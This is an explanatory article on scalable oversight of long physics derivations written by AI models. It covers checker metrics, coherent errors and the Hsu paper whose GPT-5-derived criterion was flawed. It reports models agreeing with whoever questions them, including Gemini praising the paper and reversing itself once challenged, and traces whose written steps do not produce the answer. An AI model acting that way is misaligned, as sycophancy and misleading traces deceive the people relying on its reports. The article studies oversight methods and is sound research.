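# Scalable oversight of physics derivations written by AI models

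## Why long physics derivations are hard to check

AI models now write theoretical-physics calculations that run to many pages, in fields where few people have both the knowledge and the time to follow every line. Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can reliably judge work they could not have produced or fully checked unaided. This is difficult in physics because calculations rest partly on conventions, approximations and claims about nature that no routine procedure covers. By comparison, programmers can run code against tests, and mathematicians can use software to check each inference in a proof.

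### Derivations and traces

A derivation is a chain of statements from premises to a result. Each statement should follow from the ones before it by algebra, a known law or an approximation. For a pendulum with a small heavy bob on a light string of length L, Newton's second law gives θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle of the string and g is the acceleration of gravity. This equation has no solution in elementary functions, so physicists replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly right for small swings, and get a period of T = 2π√(L/g).

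That derivation takes only a few lines, but it depends on premises (a weightless string, no air resistance), a convention (θ in radians, because replacing sin θ with θ is false in degrees) and an approximation that holds only for small angles. For a pendulum released at 90 degrees, the true period is about 18% longer than the approximation gives. A research derivation also depends on premises, conventions and approximations, but they are spread over hundreds of lines.

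A language model writes a derivation piece by piece, continuing from the problem and everything it has written so far. A trace is the full written solution, from the statement of the problem to the final answer. Researchers usually ask for numbered steps so that a checker can refer to a specific one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave 79 physics questions to three AI models and told each to number its steps and box its final answer, which produced 237 traces.

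A model writing this way can go on to the next line without testing the last one. For example, Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), which describes an AI research system, includes a problem that asks for the fidelity of a small quantum circuit as a function of the noise. Fidelity here is the probability that the circuit's state is uncorrupted, given that it passed the circuit's error checks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved the problem in 2 of 40 attempts. Most attempts ended in a fidelity of exactly 1, which would mean that noise never corrupts a state that passes the checks. Another gave a complicated formula that equals 25 at zero noise, though a probability can't exceed 1.

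Longer derivations are more likely to contain an error. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a fifty-step derivation has only about a 60% chance of being free of errors.

### What a checker has to decide

A checker is a person, model or program that examines a trace for errors. It has to determine whether there is an error, where it is, and whether it affects the conclusion.

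Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, describe a case from QFT-Bench, their set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. The task is to find how strongly the contribution of a given diagram of particle interactions diverges at high momentum, by counting the diagram's lines. Every vertex, a point where particles meet, holds one end of a line for a certain massive particle. A line inside the diagram joins two vertices, so it uses two of these ends, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna counted only one. The rest of the algebra is correct, but the final formula is wrong because it has each extra vertex adding three powers of momentum in four dimensions instead of one.

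A checker that reports only "there is an error" would be right about this trace, but a physicist would still have to reread all of it to find the error. Localization means naming the step where the error occurs. This requires a rule for choosing the step, because one false claim usually makes many later lines wrong. Yeadon and colleagues choose the first false step, which is the earliest one that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error under this rule, although a false statement made along the way is. A plausible claim does not count as false merely because it lacks a proof. They chose the earliest step over the most damaging one because assessing damage requires a second, less reliable judgement about which steps depend on which.

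Anyone who wants to use a derivation's result can hardly avoid judging how much a false step matters. The step may ruin everything after it, affect only a passing remark, or drop out of the final result. Liu and colleagues show a trace in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 computes the central charge of a field theory, a number that characterises the theory and here depends on a parameter λ. The displayed calculation gives 2 for every value of λ, but the next line, after a mention of careful sign tracking, has the correct formula. A physicist who needs only the formula can still use it, but the trace contains no method for deriving it that could be extended to a new theory.

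To score a checker, researchers run it on traces whose errors they already know. Sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Exact localization, as Yeadon and colleagues define it, is the share of all flawed traces that the checker flags and in which it names the right step. The counts below are invented and cover 100 traces, 20 of them flawed.

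| Checker | Flawed traces flagged (of 20) | Sound traces flagged (of 80) | Right step named | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads with care | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.40 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A checker that flags every trace has perfect sensitivity but is useless, because its verdicts don't help a physicist tell correct traces from flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would also mislead, because it makes careful reading look barely better than flagging nothing. Of these 100 traces, 80 are correct, so flagging nothing is right 80 times, while careful reading is right only 82 times.

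Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it doesn't reflect how common flawed traces are. The careful checker raises 26 flags, and 12 of them are false alarms. If only 2 traces in 100 were flawed, a checker with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about ten false alarms for every flawed trace it caught. So as the models it checks improve, a checker can keep the same score but become more tiresome to use, because more of its flags are false alarms.

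### Feedback on outcomes and on the process

Developers face the same choice, between looking at the end of a trace and looking at its steps, when they train a model. Outcome feedback rewards a final answer that matches a reference answer, so nobody has to read the solution. Process feedback judges the steps, so people who understand the steps have to judge them, or at least judge enough of them to train a model to imitate their judgements.

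*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school problems with whole-number answers. Both led to nearly the same rate of wrong answers, 23.5% for outcome and 22.3% for process in the simplest setting. But among solutions with a correct final answer, the best model trained directly and only on answers had a wrong step in 12.4%, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. These rates depend on how human raters' judgments are combined. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if two raters must both call a step wrong and rises to 22.8% if one is enough, but process feedback has the lower rate under either rule.

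Proofs are even harder to check, since many have no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers are also poor judges of proofs, often passing ones with obvious logical flaws. They trained a separate verifier to find faults in proofs and used its scores to train the model that writes them. With a large amount of computation, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics competition. This is good evidence that developers can train models to check reasoning, at least in mathematics. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) limits this kind of checking to steps with verifiable local answers, which open-ended work often lacks.

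### What physics lacks

Some steps of a physics derivation are easy to check, since anyone can differentiate an expression again. For much of the rest, as Hugging Face puts it, there is no compiler to catch a mistake and no test suite to run, and one wrong sign or missed boundary condition makes the whole calculation wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick, mechanical, yes-or-no checking helped models advance so fast in code and in mathematics, where languages such as Lean let software verify each inference.

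Their own benchmark illustrates the shortage. They chose only problems with a closed-form answer, so that a computer algebra program could compare each response with the reference. The program confirmed 68% of the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, the top scorer, and a judge, Claude Opus 5, accepted the remaining 32%. Algebra software can fail to match equivalent answers that differ in convention or other free choices, so roughly a third of a perfect score depends on another AI model's opinion, even though the grading covers only the last line of each trace.

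Derivations are hard to check when physicists leave their conventions unstated. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined a problem about a lattice of interacting spins that set the coupling strength to 1 and asked for the energy. The problem did not specify whether that 1 multiplies pairs of Pauli matrices or pairs of spin operators, each half as large as a Pauli matrix. The two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four, and each is correct under its own convention. A derivation that switched readings halfway through would be wrong by the same factor, even though every line looked standard.

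Errors are also hard to spot when a derivation uses a correct result outside the conditions under which it holds. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol applied a center-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments land. The argument is sound for positions at a single instant, but the fragments can land at different times. Looking up the principle in a textbook would not expose this error, because the principle itself is correct. A checker has to picture what is physically happening to see that the principle doesn't apply.

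Checking the algebra helps even less when a premise about the world is wrong. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi et al., 2025) cites the ultraviolet catastrophe, in which classical physics implied that a hot body's radiation grows without limit at short wavelengths. This prediction made no physical sense and disagreed with experiment, but rechecking the algebra would not have revealed the error, because it was in the assumptions. Max Planck's replacement for the prediction laid the foundation of quantum mechanics.

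### How capable the models are

The system described by Qiu and colleagues made news in September 2025 by scoring 23.5 of 30 points on the theory problems of that year's International Physics Olympiad, which would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants. Research-level problems still seemed out of reach at the time, but in May 2026 the best single model scored 30.6% on CritPt, a benchmark of 70 such problems.

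Much of that gap came from errors in the benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review six benchmarks and repair or discard faulty questions and answer keys. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a published CritPt score of 32.3%, scored 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues found that twelve models scored above 95% on QFT-Bench, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model behind the probability of 25.

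AI models do less well on longer derivations. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in several parts. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right, but it got every part right in only 68% of the problems. Across all five models, 78 of the 133 incomplete responses failed on exactly one part. Ansari and colleagues tried the kind of AI agents that had succeeded in mathematics on open physics problems, and have not fully solved any.

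Models at this level of skill are hard to check. A bad derivation used to have errors in many places, but now the typical failure may be one missing condition or one wrong coefficient in pages of otherwise competent work, which models can produce easily. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how the share of work that anyone can verify shrinks as machine output outgrows human oversight. If AI checkers share the blind spots of the models they check, using them only appears to solve the problem. This argument is theoretical, and the extent to which physics models share blind spots has to be measured.

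### Scalable oversight

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted slightly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who asked how to use limited human oversight effectively in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Long derivations are hard to check for both reasons, because reviewers have limited time and may know less than the model.

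Scalable oversight rests on the hope that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A sudoku, for example, takes perhaps an hour to solve but a minute to verify. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) connects this idea to a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" convinces a weak "verifier" that the output of a hard computation is correct. The classical theorems in that branch do not extend to computations that consult an outside source of answers, and efficient verification is impossible for arbitrary computations of this kind. A physicist's judgement that an approximation holds seems similar to consulting such a source.

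When checking a derivation is no easier than producing it, watching the model more closely does not help. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that once a system is more competent than its verifier, the verifier cannot tell whether the system is right, even with perfect observation. Oversight methods then have to combine weaker evidence into a judgment, which can be confident but wrong.

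Bowman and colleagues proposed a way to test these methods before anyone has to depend on them, based on an earlier idea, sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. A first trial used known answers in place of experts. People who questioned an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial used multiple-choice questions and had only ten participants, two of whom the researchers left out because they knew too much. A physics version would need experts who can reliably judge a long derivation.

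## What a coherent error is

A coherent error is a false claim that later steps use consistently, so that the derivation contains no visible contradiction. This makes it harder for experts to find in a long derivation than an error that leads to an absurd result or makes one line disagree with another. The claim can be a formula, a premise, a convention or an assumption about what the problem means. A false remark that the solver never uses again does not count.

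The word "visible" matters because every false claim contradicts something, whether a theorem, a measurement or the problem statement. When the error is coherent, at least one side of the contradiction is missing from the page, so comparing lines of the trace won't reveal it. The reader has to supply what is missing from memory, a book or a fresh calculation. A specialist may therefore easily spot an error that other readers can't see.

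### A sphere treated as a cylinder

A solid sphere starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a ramp, dropping through a height h of 0.70 m. How fast is it moving at the bottom? Gravity supplies a fixed amount of energy, and the sphere divides it between moving forward and spinning. The share that goes into spin depends on the moment of inertia I, which measures how hard it is to set a body spinning. For a solid sphere of mass M and radius R, I is 2/5 MR². For a solid cylinder it is 1/2 MR², because more of the mass lies far from the axis. Suppose a solver writes this:

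1. Energy conservation gives Mgh = ½Mv² + ½Iω², where v is the speed of the center and ω is the rate of spin.
2. The sphere rolls without slipping, so ω = v/R.
3. The moment of inertia is I = ½MR².
4. The energy of the spin is therefore ½ × ½MR² × v²/R² = ¼Mv².
5. Substituting this into step 1 gives Mgh = ¾Mv².
6. The speed is v = √(4gh/3).
7. With g = 9.8 m/s² and h = 0.70 m, v = 3.02 m/s.

Step 3 is false. With the right moment of inertia, the rotational energy is 1/5 Mv², and the speed is √(10gh/7), or 3.13 m/s.

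Steps 4 to 7 follow correctly from step 3, and the result looks plausible. It has the units of speed, and the mass and radius cancel, as they should. The sphere is also slower than a block sliding without friction, which would reach 3.70 m/s, as it should be, because none of the block's energy goes into spin. Putting the answer back into the energy equation would not reveal the error either. For each kilogram, 4.57 joules go into forward motion and 2.29 into spin, which add up to the 6.86 joules that gravity supplies. But this check uses the same wrong moment of inertia, so it would balance for any value the solver had chosen in step 3. The answer is only 3.4% too low, an error too small to notice by intuition.

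Every line of the derivation would be true if the object were a cylinder instead of a sphere. A checker who only asks whether each line follows from the ones before will therefore pass steps 4 to 7. Step 3 doesn't follow from earlier lines because it is a fact the solver brought in from outside, so the checker has to compare it with the object in the problem.

### Defects that look similar

Small changes to the same trace produce other defects, which need different checks and can be much easier or harder to find even when the wrong answer is the same. Suppose the solver writes 2/5 MR² in step 3 but uses ½MR² in step 4. The speed still comes out as 3.02 m/s, but steps 3 and 4 are now inconsistent, and anyone who can substitute one formula into another will find the slip without knowing what a moment of inertia is.

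A gap in justification is a missing reason for a claim that may well be true. Step 1 leaves out friction, which acts where the sphere touches the ramp. Energy conservation holds anyway, because the point of contact is momentarily at rest and friction does no work there. A strict reader could ask for that explanation, but leaving it out doesn't make the step false. Gaps still matter because they can conceal a coherent error. If the problem hadn't specified rolling without slipping, step 2 would be an assumption, and on a steep, slippery ramp it would be false, even though the trace would look the same.

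Models also try approaches and then abandon them. A model might start by treating the sphere as a sliding block, get 3.70 m/s, then start again to include the spin. Nothing later uses the 3.70 m/s, so there is no coherent error. If the model also wrote that all the energy goes into forward motion, that statement is an error under Yeadon and colleagues' rule for the first false step, but it doesn't affect the result.

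Two errors can cancel and leave a correct answer. Suppose the solver swaps the fractions in two formulas, taking the moment of inertia as ½MR² and the rotational energy as 2/5 Iω² instead of ½Iω². The energy is still 1/5 Mv², which is correct, so the solver also gets the right speed, 3.13 m/s. A grader who looks only at the answer will pass the solution, but a checker who knows either formula can find an error in the trace.

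Finally, the written argument may not be the one that produced the answer. The rolling sphere appears in many textbooks, so a model could recall √(10gh/7) and then write steps that lead to it. If those steps are all true, the derivation is sound, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve a problem that no textbook covers. Readers can see the mismatch only when the steps don't lead to the recalled result. This probably happened in Claude Opus 4.6's central-charge trace, where the correct formula didn't follow from the calculation above it.

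Researchers studied this kind of backward working before models could do much physics. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, expanded derivations from Wikipedia into small steps and split them into 218 short derivations. They gave language models the premises and the goal equation and asked for the steps between. They then removed one or two premises to provoke reasoning that was "algebraically coherent, yet unphysical", since a model would have to recall the missing physics or find another route.

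The models wrote worse derivations when they were given fewer premises, and Meadows and colleagues concluded that the models mostly ignored the physical context and reverse-engineered the solution. Automatic scoring did little to help find the failures. In one derivation about the uncertainty principle, GPT-4 got an integral wrong by a factor of 2π, but the derivation still scored 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of text overlap with the reference derivation. These models were far weaker than current ones, and supplying the goal equation encourages models to work backward, so the study is more useful as an early description of the problem than as a guide to how often it happens now.

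### The right algebra for another question

Anyone with a table of moments of inertia can correct the sphere derivation in a minute. An error is much harder to find when the main calculation is right but answers a different question from the one the author asked. The best-documented case is a paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, which *Physics Letters B* accepted in 2025. Its central criterion came from OpenAI's GPT-5.

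Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a system's state changes with time. In the standard theory the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state, so the theory is linear, meaning that the sum of two possible histories is also a possible history. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions, in which the Hamiltonian depends on the state through expectation values, the average results that measurements would give.

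Relativity comes in because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. There are many equally good ways to slice spacetime into successive moments, and physical predictions must not depend on the choice. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger found an equation for how the quantum state changes when one pushes a slice forward slightly at a single place. Now take two places on the slice, x and y, so that no light signal can pass between them. One can push the slice forward at x and then at y, or at y and then at x. Both orders end on the same slice, so they must give the same state:

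[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is the effect of a push at x, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders. This is the Tomonaga–Schwinger condition. In a linear theory it reduces to [H(x), H(y)] = 0, where H(x) is the contribution of the point x to the Hamiltonian. Quantities commute if their order makes no difference, and microcausality is the rule that local quantities commute at such separations.

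A nonlinear theory adds a complication. A push at y changes the state, and the changed state may alter the Hamiltonian at x. If N is the part of the Hamiltonian that depends on the state, the condition becomes

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

where δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x that a push at y causes, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Hsu applied this criterion to three nonlinear theories. Weinberg's local version passed, provided that microcausality holds. A version in which the Hamiltonian at one point depends on averages at other points failed, as did a model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran in which it depends on averages in the point's past.

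Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued that this criterion tests whether the Hamiltonian is local, not whether the theory is linear. A local Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each involve only one point. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he paired each of the three nonlinear Hamiltonians with a linear one and compared the results. In the table, O and P are measurable quantities, angle brackets mark an average in the current state, and G limits the influences on x to those that had time to reach it.

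| Points in each term | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| One point | O(x): passes | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x): passes |
| Two points | O(y)P(x): fails | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x): fails |
| Two points, with a delay | G(x,y)O(y)P(x): fails | G(x,y)⟨O(y)⟩P(x): fails |

The result changes between rows but never between columns. As with the sphere, the calculation correctly answers a different question, but here a reader can't catch the mistake by checking a table. Someone has to think of applying the criterion to a linear theory, where a test for nonlinearity should give a negative result.

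### The two-spin example

Weinberg's local version is the important case because it passes the criterion even though physicists have known for 35 years that it conflicts with relativity. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified this conflict, and Oppenheim illustrates it with two spins. Alice and Bob are far apart, and each holds one spin of an entangled pair in a singlet state. Neither spin has a direction of its own, but if Alice and Bob measure along the same axis, they always get opposite results.

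Let Z be Bob's spin along the vertical axis, with +1 for up and −1 for down, and let his Hamiltonian be λ⟨Z⟩Z, where λ is a constant and ⟨Z⟩ is the average of Z. At first ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so Bob's Hamiltonian is zero too. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's spin is down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and his Hamiltonian instantly becomes −λZ, however far apart they are.

Alice can turn this into a message by tilting her measuring axis to 45 degrees. Bob's spin then points one way or the other along the tilted axis, with equal chances. The average of Z is positive in one case and negative in the other, so the nonlinear Hamiltonian turns the spin about the vertical axis in opposite directions. Because the two cases also start on opposite sides of that axis, they both swing toward the same side. Over many pairs, Bob finds a net sideways spin if Alice has measured and none if she hasn't, so he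 can learn her choice sooner than light could carry it to him. In linear quantum mechanics both cases turn in the same direction, so their sideways spins cancel.

The Tomonaga–Schwinger criterion can't detect this, because it only compares the effects of pushing the slice forward at two places. Alice's measurement doesn't push the slice forward, and a signal arises only when there is a measurement on an entangled pair.

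### Where the false step is

Hsu's paper contains a false step in the narrow sense. Hsu found that Weinberg's local version passes if microcausality holds, but argued that microcausality can't last in a nonlinear theory. In a linear theory, one fixed operator evolves every measurable quantity in time, and quantities that commute at the start keep commuting. In a nonlinear theory this operator depends on the state, so Hsu saw no guarantee that the quantities would keep commuting. The abstract states the conclusion more strongly, as a violation of the condition.

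Nirmalya Kajuri, a physicist who explained the paper on his blog, noticed the jump. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, he pointed out that the argument shows at most that microcausality need not hold, and he suspected that it does hold. Lajos Diósi, a physicist at the Wigner Research Center in Budapest, confirmed this a few months later. The reason, as Diósi (2026) explains in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, is that the operator still acts on measurable quantities in the ordinary way. For a given starting state it is some definite operator U, and it carries every quantity A forward to U†AU, where U†U = 1. For two quantities A and B this gives

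[U†AU, U†BU] = U†[A, B]U

The right-hand side is zero whenever A and B commute at the start, even though U depends on the starting state. *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, 2026) later gave a general proof for Hamiltonians that depend on the state through expectation values. So the local nonlinear theory satisfies the condition that Hsu's paper claims it violates.

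Diósi also traced part of the argument to a 2014 paper in which Hsu and a coauthor showed that a nonlinear theory instantly entangles distant regions. Hsu had cited this result as support. Diósi accepts it for the theory in that paper, which was nonlocal from the start, but not for a local theory. The result is correct but was applied outside the conditions under which it holds, as was the center-of-mass argument that GPT-5.6 Sol applied to an exploding projectile.

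Under the rule of the first false step, a checker would probably mark the claim about microcausality. But correcting that claim wouldn't save the paper. It would leave a criterion that passes the very theory it was supposed to rule out, and that is Oppenheim's objection. The more basic mistake is the choice of criterion, and no single equation contains it. (People may also disagree about the first false step in much simpler traces, as a later section discusses.)

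The specialists also don't fully agree on the right answer. Oppenheim concludes from the two-spin example that Weinberg's local version violates relativity. Diósi accepts that it allows signals faster than light, but holds that its equation still respects relativity's freedom to choose any slicing, since the signals come from measurements. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, argue that a nonlinear theory need not allow such signals if the nonlinear effect at each point depends only on what could have influenced that point from its past. All of them reject Hsu's argument, but a grader who used one specialist's conclusion as the reference answer might have marked another's wrong.

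Kajuri was less critical of the paper than most. He thought the criterion might still be useful for ruling out theories whose nonlocality is hard to see, and he considered the Kaplan–Rajendran model's failure to meet it potentially the most important result. That result may not hold, because the theory that Fedida and Kent propose also depends on the past of each point, and they find that it satisfies the condition. Pushing the slice forward at y can't change anything in the past of x.

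Kajuri also objects to the starting point, citing a result from the late 1990s by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan that evolution between arbitrary slices generally breaks down in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest quantum field. If so, the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation may not be well defined. Hsu replied in the comments that the result concerns the accumulated change between distant slices, whereas his criterion concerns tiny changes to a slice. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't address the other objections.

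### How the error got through

The project started when Hsu tested GPT-5's comprehension of his 2014 paper. He considered its summary perfect and pressed the model to go further. According to Hsu's account, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, GPT-5 then proposed the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach and wrote the equations at the core of the new paper. Kajuri notes that Hsu had given GPT-5 a substantial hint by asking it to consider the quantum state of the whole field, but still found the idea clever for a machine.

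Hsu then used a procedure he calls generate and verify, in which one copy of a model writes a step of the research and a separate copy, told to be skeptical, checks it. He used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 also took part in the final rounds of verification. The five models come from five companies, and different models should make different mistakes, but several checkers can still miss the same errors, for reasons a later section examines.

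The journal's reviewers also accepted the paper. At least one of them seems to have engaged with the physics, because the chapter list for Hsu's podcast episode, Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, describes the Kaplan–Rajendran model as a test case from a referee. But that model is another nonlinear theory, so adding it could not expose the flaw, as a linear theory with a nonlocal Hamiltonian would have done immediately.

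Readers of the paper would not have known to be especially wary of the criterion. The acknowledgements mention AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", and Hsu described GPT-5's larger role elsewhere. A commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025) objected to this, but Oppenheim credited Hsu with being open about the model's contribution.

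Oppenheim, a specialist who already knew the right answer, didn't see the flaw immediately either. In the first version of his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he wrote that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics and complained only that the paper was unnecessary, because Gisin and Polchinski had answered the question decades before. He later looked more closely, realized that the criterion had nothing to do with nonlinearity, and updated the post.

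He also asked three of the leading models of the time, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review the paper. Oppenheim reports that all three missed the error until he pointed them to it, and that GPT-5.1 then called his challenge "exactly the right one". GPT-5.1 had noticed without help that the paper contributed nothing new, while Gemini had praised it as a breakthrough and reversed itself when Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. He describes the same pattern with a paper in *Nature* by Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl on gravity and entanglement. He told a model to look for at least two significant mistakes, and it couldn't find them, but it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed after reading his group's critique.

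These trials were informal. Oppenheim doesn't report his prompts or how many times he tried, and he didn't test how often the models object to sound papers. The late agreement is weak evidence because models tend to agree with whoever is asking. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with the stronger models released since, so the results describe models from the end of 2025. Repeating it on the same paper would now prove little, as newer models may have been trained on the critiques.

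In *How useful is AI for research?* (2026), an article for *The Spectator*, Hsu called the models brilliant but unreliable. He wrote that calculation mistakes worry him less than a wrong conceptual leap in persuasive prose that sounds as if it belongs in the literature. Models had sent him on "unproductive wild goose chases" into distant fields, and he recommended using several verifiers from different model families. The article appeared two months after Oppenheim's critique, but Hsu still presented his own paper as a peer-reviewed success and did not mention the objections.

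Hsu replied to Oppenheim in a comment on the blog post. He said that the criterion rules out the Kaplan–Rajendran model and may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks, and that the question deserves a closer look in quantum field theory. This does not answer the objection that the criterion gives the same results for linear theories. In the companion paper on his method, which The Decoder quotes, Hsu warned that non-experts who use AI in frontier research are likely to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output". In this case, the user was an expert who had been publishing on the same question since 2014.

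## What grading by the final answer misses

Answer-only grading checks whether a solution's final answer matches a reference answer and ignores the steps before it. A program usually does the matching. Ansari and colleagues graded all six of their physics benchmarks this way, including PRISM-Physics, which also offers a method for scoring the steps.

Deciding whether two numerical answers match requires a carefully chosen tolerance. The sphere in the previous section reaches the bottom of its ramp at 3.13 m/s. A solver who rounds g up to 10 gets 3.16, and one who uses a cylinder's moment of inertia gets 3.02. A 2% tolerance accepts the rounding and rejects the wrong moment of inertia, but a 5% tolerance accepts both.

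Formulas are harder to grade because the same formula can be written in many ways. A computer algebra program can subtract one answer from the other and try to reduce the difference to zero, or substitute random values into both and compare the results. Cruder graders compare how the formulas are written. The benchmark PHYBench does this, and gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. An AI judge can recognise such equivalences but also makes mistakes.

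Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided most of this by asking for numbers instead of formulas. They collected 50 unpublished research problems, one of which asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. They added values for the axion's mass and the solid's properties, then asked for the rate as a number, which a wrong formula is unlikely to produce.

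Grading by the final answer takes little work and is easy to repeat. The 50 problems span eleven areas of physics, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, yet the team could grade five AI systems on the whole set twice. The verdicts are also hard to dispute, whereas expert readers often disagree. When Ansari and colleagues had two reviewers classify what had gone wrong in each of 196 rejected answers, the two disagreed on 56.

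### False steps that leave the answer intact

A correct-answer error is a false step in a trace whose final answer is correct. Suppose the question is now whether the sphere beats a hoop to the bottom of the ramp. A rolling body with moment of inertia kMR² reaches a speed of √(2gh/(1 + k)) after dropping through a height h, so the body with the smaller k wins. A hoop has k = 1 because all its mass is at the rim. The solver who uses k = 1/2 for the sphere, instead of 2/5, still concludes that the sphere wins, as would anyone who used a value below 1.

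Whether the error makes the final answer wrong depends on the question. In a race against a solid cylinder, the same solver would wrongly predict a tie. If the question asked by what factor the sphere's speed would increase after twice the drop, k would cancel and any value of k would give the right answer, √2. Two errors can also cancel each other, like the swapped fractions in the previous section.

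Some correct answers are lucky guesses. One PRISM-Physics question offered three options for how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gave neither a distance nor a speed. No derivation can answer it, yet a random guess has a one-in-three chance of earning full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient, and the grader marked it wrong.

A model can also reach a correct answer from memory. CritPt's designers used unpublished problems to rule out guessing and retrieval, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail at complex physics tasks*. But new problems only prevent a model from recalling the final answer. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems, many of which depend on detailed formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of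 the literature. A model can therefore insert a remembered formula into the middle of a trace without being able to derive it.

### How often correct answers have invalid reasoning

The best measurements come from mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions that two models of that year, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote for competition problems. Graduate students with competition experience read each solution and labeled its reasoning sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Three of the students in turn reviewed every label.

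| Source of problems | Problems with a final answer | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

About half of the correct answers rested on unsound reasoning. The readers rejected solutions that spotted a pattern in a few cases and never proved it, as well as those containing false statements, so the share with false statements must be lower. Rejections for unproved patterns probably explain much of the zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the answer is often easy to guess and the proof is the hard part. The models tested are now old.

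*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of human readers to check every line of a solution. This is possible because the word problems are computer-generated, so the quantities each step needs are known. In one example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To find a manatee's total organs, a solver should add the glands and the ilea. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea gets the same total, because the numbers of manatees and glands are both 21, but the program rejects it for using the wrong quantity.

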